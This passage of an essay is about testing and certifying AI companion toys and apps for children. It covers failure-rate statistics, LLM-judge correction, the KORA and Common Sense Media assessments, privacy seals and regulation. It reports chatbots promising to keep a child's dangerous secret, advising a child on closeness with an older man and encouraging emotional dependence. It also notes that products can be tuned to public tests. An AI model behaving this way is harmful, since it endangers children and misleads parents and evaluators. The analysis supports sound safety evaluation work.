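(1 − p)ⁿ

If a product has no failures in n test conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. With 3,000 conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A product with a higher failure rate would have no failures in 3,000 conversations less than 5% of the time.

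If children have 100,000 similar conversations a day with a product, a failure rate just below this bound would still mean nearly 100 failures a day. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to show that the product fails less than once a day.

A few failures don't make it impossible to meet the limit, but they increase the number of conversations needed:

| Failures found | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
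|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Barnaby's claim covers only "similar" conversations, meaning those in which a child reveals a dangerous secret. If one in every 1,000 conversations is of this kind, 100,000 daily conversations would include 100 of them. A 0.1% failure rate would then mean one broken promise to a parent every ten days on average, rather than the 100 a day that would result if the rate applied to all conversations. A maker therefore needs to know how often each situation arises as well as how often the product handles it badly.

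The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent, which they may not be. Suppose Barnaby always fails in one out of every 200 situations and never fails in the others, so his overall failure rate is 0.5%. A tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 30 times, making 3,000 conversations. The chance that none of the 100 scenarios is one in which he fails is 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰), and in that case all 3,000 conversations will be clean. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.1%, when the true failure rate is five times as high. Adding scenarios would help much more than repeating the same ones.

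Evaluators may be able to estimate very rare failures with less testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Its method estimates the probability of a bad reply to each query, instead of recording only whether one reply was bad. It then extrapolates from how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. From 1,000 test queries, for example, it can forecast the probability of a bad reply to the riskiest query among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, though, so they would be better as an early warning than as grounds for passing a safety test.

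### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Nobody can read every conversation in tests this large, so an LLM judge usually scores them. Its mistakes can change the result a lot. Take a judge that catches 80% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and give it 10,000 conversations, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 200 | 160 |
| Safe | 9,800 | 196 |
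| Total | 10,000 | 356 |

The failure rate based on the judge's labels is 3.56%, nearly twice the true rate, even though the judge misses a fifth of the failures. It wrongly flags only a small share of safe conversations, but these are so much more common than failures that its false alarms outnumber the failures it catches.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians have long used for imperfect medical tests. Written for failure rates, it is:

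true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (3.56% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 1.56% / 78%, or 2%, which is correct.

The same judge can also make a product look safer than it is. If the true failure rate were 40%, the judge would report 33.2%, because the failures it missed would outnumber its false alarms. The errors cancel out at a true rate of about 9%, so uncorrected scores tend to overstate failure rates below that level and understate those above it, which narrows the gap between safer and less safe products.

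To use the correction, testers need to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label some of the conversations. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this labelling, which can be large. In the example, the corrected failure rate would be 0.7% if the false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 2%, and 3.2% if it were 1%. When failures are rare, nearly all of the uncertainty from labelling comes from the false-alarm rate, so people should label many more safe conversations than unsafe ones.

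Comparing products also requires a separate set of human labels for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one set may not suit every model. A judge might, for example, wrongly flag an affectionate bear's replies more often than a dry homework helper's. Correcting the bear's score with the helper's error rates would then make the bear look less safe than it is. The correction magnifies such errors, especially when the judge is weak.

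For a limit as low as 0.1%, the correction isn't enough. This judge would flag 2.00% of conversations with a perfect product and 2.08% with one exactly at the limit, a difference too small to rely on. It is better for people to review every conversation the judge flags. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false alarms, but it doesn't catch the failures the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of failures, testers need 3,750 conversations with no confirmed failures to support the 0.1% bound, instead of 3,000. If it might catch as few as 67%, they need about 4,500.

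All of this treats human judgement as the truth, but experts can disagree. In Mock and colleagues' study, agreement among the three clinicians who rated each conversation was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most people could agree on whether Barnaby promised to keep a secret, but they would find it harder to agree on whether he encouraged emotional dependence. A very low failure rate would therefore mean less for emotional dependence, and the assurance should report how much the reviewers disagreed about subtle harms like this.

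### What KORA Apps measures

No existing scheme meets all of these requirements. KORA Apps, which applies the KORA benchmark to finished products, probably comes closest to testing what a child experiences. Its testers use each app through its normal interface, with the default filters and settings. It keeps the original benchmark's simulated child and LLM judge but uses the age groups 10–12 and 13–17. The method KORA describes also includes 22 checks of the product itself, from its shop listing and sign-up process to its account settings. Each app receives a grade from A to E based on both the benchmark tests and these checks.

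Of the 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, 47% failed, and no app got an A. Seven apps advised a child on building a closer relationship with a man in his twenties. Ten accepted a child's full name, address and daily school schedule without warning the child about sharing them.

The two parts of the test found different problems. Eight apps had no real way for a child to report abuse to an authority that could act, which a conversation alone might not reveal. But KORA found that the apps' settings looked safer than their conversations, which is good evidence against certifying a companion by checking its filters, policies and parental controls without also testing its conversations.

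KORA Apps ran 104 conversations with each app, four for each of 26 risks. That is enough to identify a bad app but not to show that an app is safe. If an app failed 49 of the 104 conversations, its true failure rate on this mix of risks would probably be between 38% and 57%. But four conversations about grooming with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% on that risk, and even 104 conversations with no failures would only put the overall rate below about 3%. The conversations are also short, as KORA acknowledges, so they can't show what happens over weeks of use.

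### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media uses both human researchers and benchmarks to test apps and toys. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the researchers pose as a range of teenagers, use accounts set up for children where possible, and often repeat a prompt to see how much the answers vary. The organization publishes its assessment whether or not the company cooperates.

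The method handles severe harms particularly well. It has separate "Red Lines", including help with suicide, sexual exploitation and disordered eating, and good results elsewhere can't offset a failure on these. It rates a severe harm as High even when the harm is "unlikely", and as Unacceptable when it is "infrequent". KORA's single grade, by contrast, could let good settings make up for some dangerous conversations.

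Common Sense Media also publishes a pass mark, which requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. Testers could show this with 59 disclosures if the product caught them all, so strong evidence doesn't always require thousands of conversations. But the pass mark still allows five misses in every 100 clear disclosures, and it doesn't cover hints, which chatbots handle much worse. The ratings also use words like "unlikely" and "infrequent" without published numbers, so another tester couldn't apply the ratings in exactly the same way.

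The institute that runs these assessments gets part of its money from industry, including companies whose products it tests. It says it has complete editorial control. Its harsh ratings of several products support this, but public funding would remove doubt about its independence.

### Seals and legal audits

Seals are the easiest assurance for parents to see, but they often cover something other than conversation. kidSAFE offers a seal for developers of AI products such as chatbots and interactive toys. The seal's requirements include attending educational seminars and having a complaints procedure. kidSAFE also offers a participation seal for products that are "not yet ready to be tested for certification". Its full safety certificate involves an audit against guidelines on chat features, parental controls and age-appropriate content.

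Other seals concern privacy. kidSAFE+ COPPA certifies that a product complies with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an American law. ESRB's *Kids Seal Certified Products* describes a similar seal from the organisation that rates video games, which regularly reviews products after certifying them. These checks are worthwhile, but a toy that handles a child's data lawfully can still tell the child where to find matches.

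Companies can blur this difference. Miko's press release *Miko AI-Powered Robot Companions Are kidSAFE+ COPPA Certified* (GlobeNewswire, 2025) presented the privacy seal as confirming that the robots were "safe and privacy-compliant". Two months later, the senators wrote that their staff had found what appeared to be all of Miko's audio replies open to the public, covering thousands of conversations with children. Although the seal covered privacy, it hadn't prevented this basic failure, and the senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done before certifying the robots.

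The audits required by Adam's Law check a company's controls and records, and IEEE 2089 concerns its design process. The table compares the main schemes:

| | KORA Apps | Common Sense Media | Children's seals | Adam's Law audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Conversations and product checks | Conversations and expert judgement | Policies, features and data practices | Company records and controls |
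| Long conversations | No | Several turns, with no set length | Not the focus | Not required |
| Pass mark | Grades A to E | Set for each test plan | Meeting the seal's rules | Following suitable policies |
| Checks over time | One dated snapshot | Dated assessments | Regular reviews for some seals | Every two years, or before a riskier change |
| What the public sees | Conversations, scores and method | Ratings and method | A seal and a listing | A high-level summary |

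A sensible system could have an auditor confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, and a separate laboratory run the test conversations. The main thing still missing is a long test with an acceptable failure rate set in advance.

### Whether simulated children are good enough

Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, told Education Week that AI toys had not been tested on children "in a realistic way". An assurance based on simulated children is open to the same complaint. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk to AI as real children do, and no teenagers checked the messages in Mock and colleagues' study.

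The objection that simulated children differ from real ones matters more when a companion passes a test than when it fails. If Barnaby promises a simulated seven-year-old that he will keep a dangerous secret, the test has shown that he can make such a promise. A pass is weaker evidence, because real children may still find wordings that the simulation didn't. This is a good reason to limit the claims based on a pass, but the test is still worth running.

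Testers can also improve the simulation without exposing children to unsafe replies. Teenagers could read the simulated messages and flag the ones they would never send. With consent, companies could share records of what children actually ask, when they show distress and how their reliance on a companion changes. Herlin notes that only AI companies can currently see this. Adam's Law already requires operators to test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Requiring similar checks of simulated conversations would be a small extension.

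### Tuning, cost and false comfort

Companies can tune a product to a known test. Common Sense Media accepts that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm. This risk is greatest with open tests like KORA, whose code and scenarios anyone can download. Open tests are still useful because companies can use them to find and fix problems before launch. But once a company has used a set of scenarios to improve its prompt, its score on them is no longer independent evidence of safety.

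The remedy is to keep some test scenarios secret and replace them regularly. If Barnaby failed 1% of the public scenarios and 6% of equally difficult new ones, its maker had probably tuned it to the public ones, and the assurance should use the 6% failure rate.

Cost is a more serious concern for small companies. Herlin observes that most product builders have no red team, meaning staff who attack their own product to find its faults. A standard KORA test needs only seven model calls per conversation. A 60-exchange test needs at least 120, each processing a longer conversation than the last. At the pace assumed for Ella and Barnaby, the longer test would use roughly 500,000 tokens per conversation, or 1.9 billion for 3,750 conversations. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, testing one harm would cost about $950, excluding the cost of judging.

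The human work would probably cost more. With a 2% false-alarm rate, people would have to read about 75 safe conversations that the judge had flagged, which would take 25 hours at 20 minutes each. They would also have to label conversations to measure the judge's errors. For ten harms, the false alarms alone would take about 250 hours. A small company could struggle to pay for that every time it changed its model.

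But the small size of Barnaby's maker doesn't make Ella any safer. Public money could pay for shared scenarios and judges, and model developers could publish tests of the models they license. A small company could also sell a simpler product. A bear that chooses from 50 approved stories and stops after 20 minutes has far fewer ways to fail than one that will talk about anything for an hour, so it needs much less testing.

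A certificate may also give parents false comfort. They might leave a child alone with a certified toy for longer, or assume that a test for dangerous content also covered loneliness. Miko's press release shows how easily a narrow certification can be presented as a general promise of safety. A certificate should state the tested claims in plain words, list the important harms it doesn't cover, and expire when the model changes. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares its approach to independent crash tests for cars. The comparison is good in many ways, but a companion's model, unlike a car's frame, can change overnight after it is tested.

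Some parents would still misread the certificate. That is acceptable if the alternative is a claim of "safe for ages 3 and up" with no evidence, but not if the certificate is based on a three-turn test.

### Who should set the acceptable failure rate

Testing can measure how often Barnaby promises to keep a dangerous secret, but the acceptable rate depends on how bad the harm is, how many children it affects, and what they would lose if the product were unavailable or refused more requests.

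A public regulator, under powers from an elected legislature, should set the limits on failures. The maker shouldn't set them because it earns money from lenient limits, and JCOTS concluded from the history of social media that voluntary commitments by companies have done little to prevent harm. Testers shouldn't set them alone either, because expertise in measuring failures gives them no special authority to accept those failures on a child's behalf. Clinicians could advise on severity, and parents and young people on which risks they would accept. The regulator should publish its reasons so that others can challenge them.

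Limits on failure rates should vary by harm. An awkward answer about where babies come from might be tolerable once in 100 conversations, while help with hiding self-harm should be far rarer. Missed help and false alarms should also have separate limits, because a company could meet a single limit on harmful replies by making its companion refuse almost everything.

It is less obvious whether large companies should face stricter limits. Ella faces the same 0.1% risk whether her bear has 100 owners or a million. But at the same rate, the larger company causes more harm, and it can better afford the tests needed to prove a lower rate. The regulator could set a minimum standard for every product, so that children with less popular toys are still protected, and a stricter standard for products above a certain number of users.

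What companies can currently achieve should influence how soon a limit takes effect, but not how much harm to children it allows. If no company can show that a toy bear capable of open-ended conversation meets the limit for seven-year-olds, companies can still sell one that tells only approved stories.
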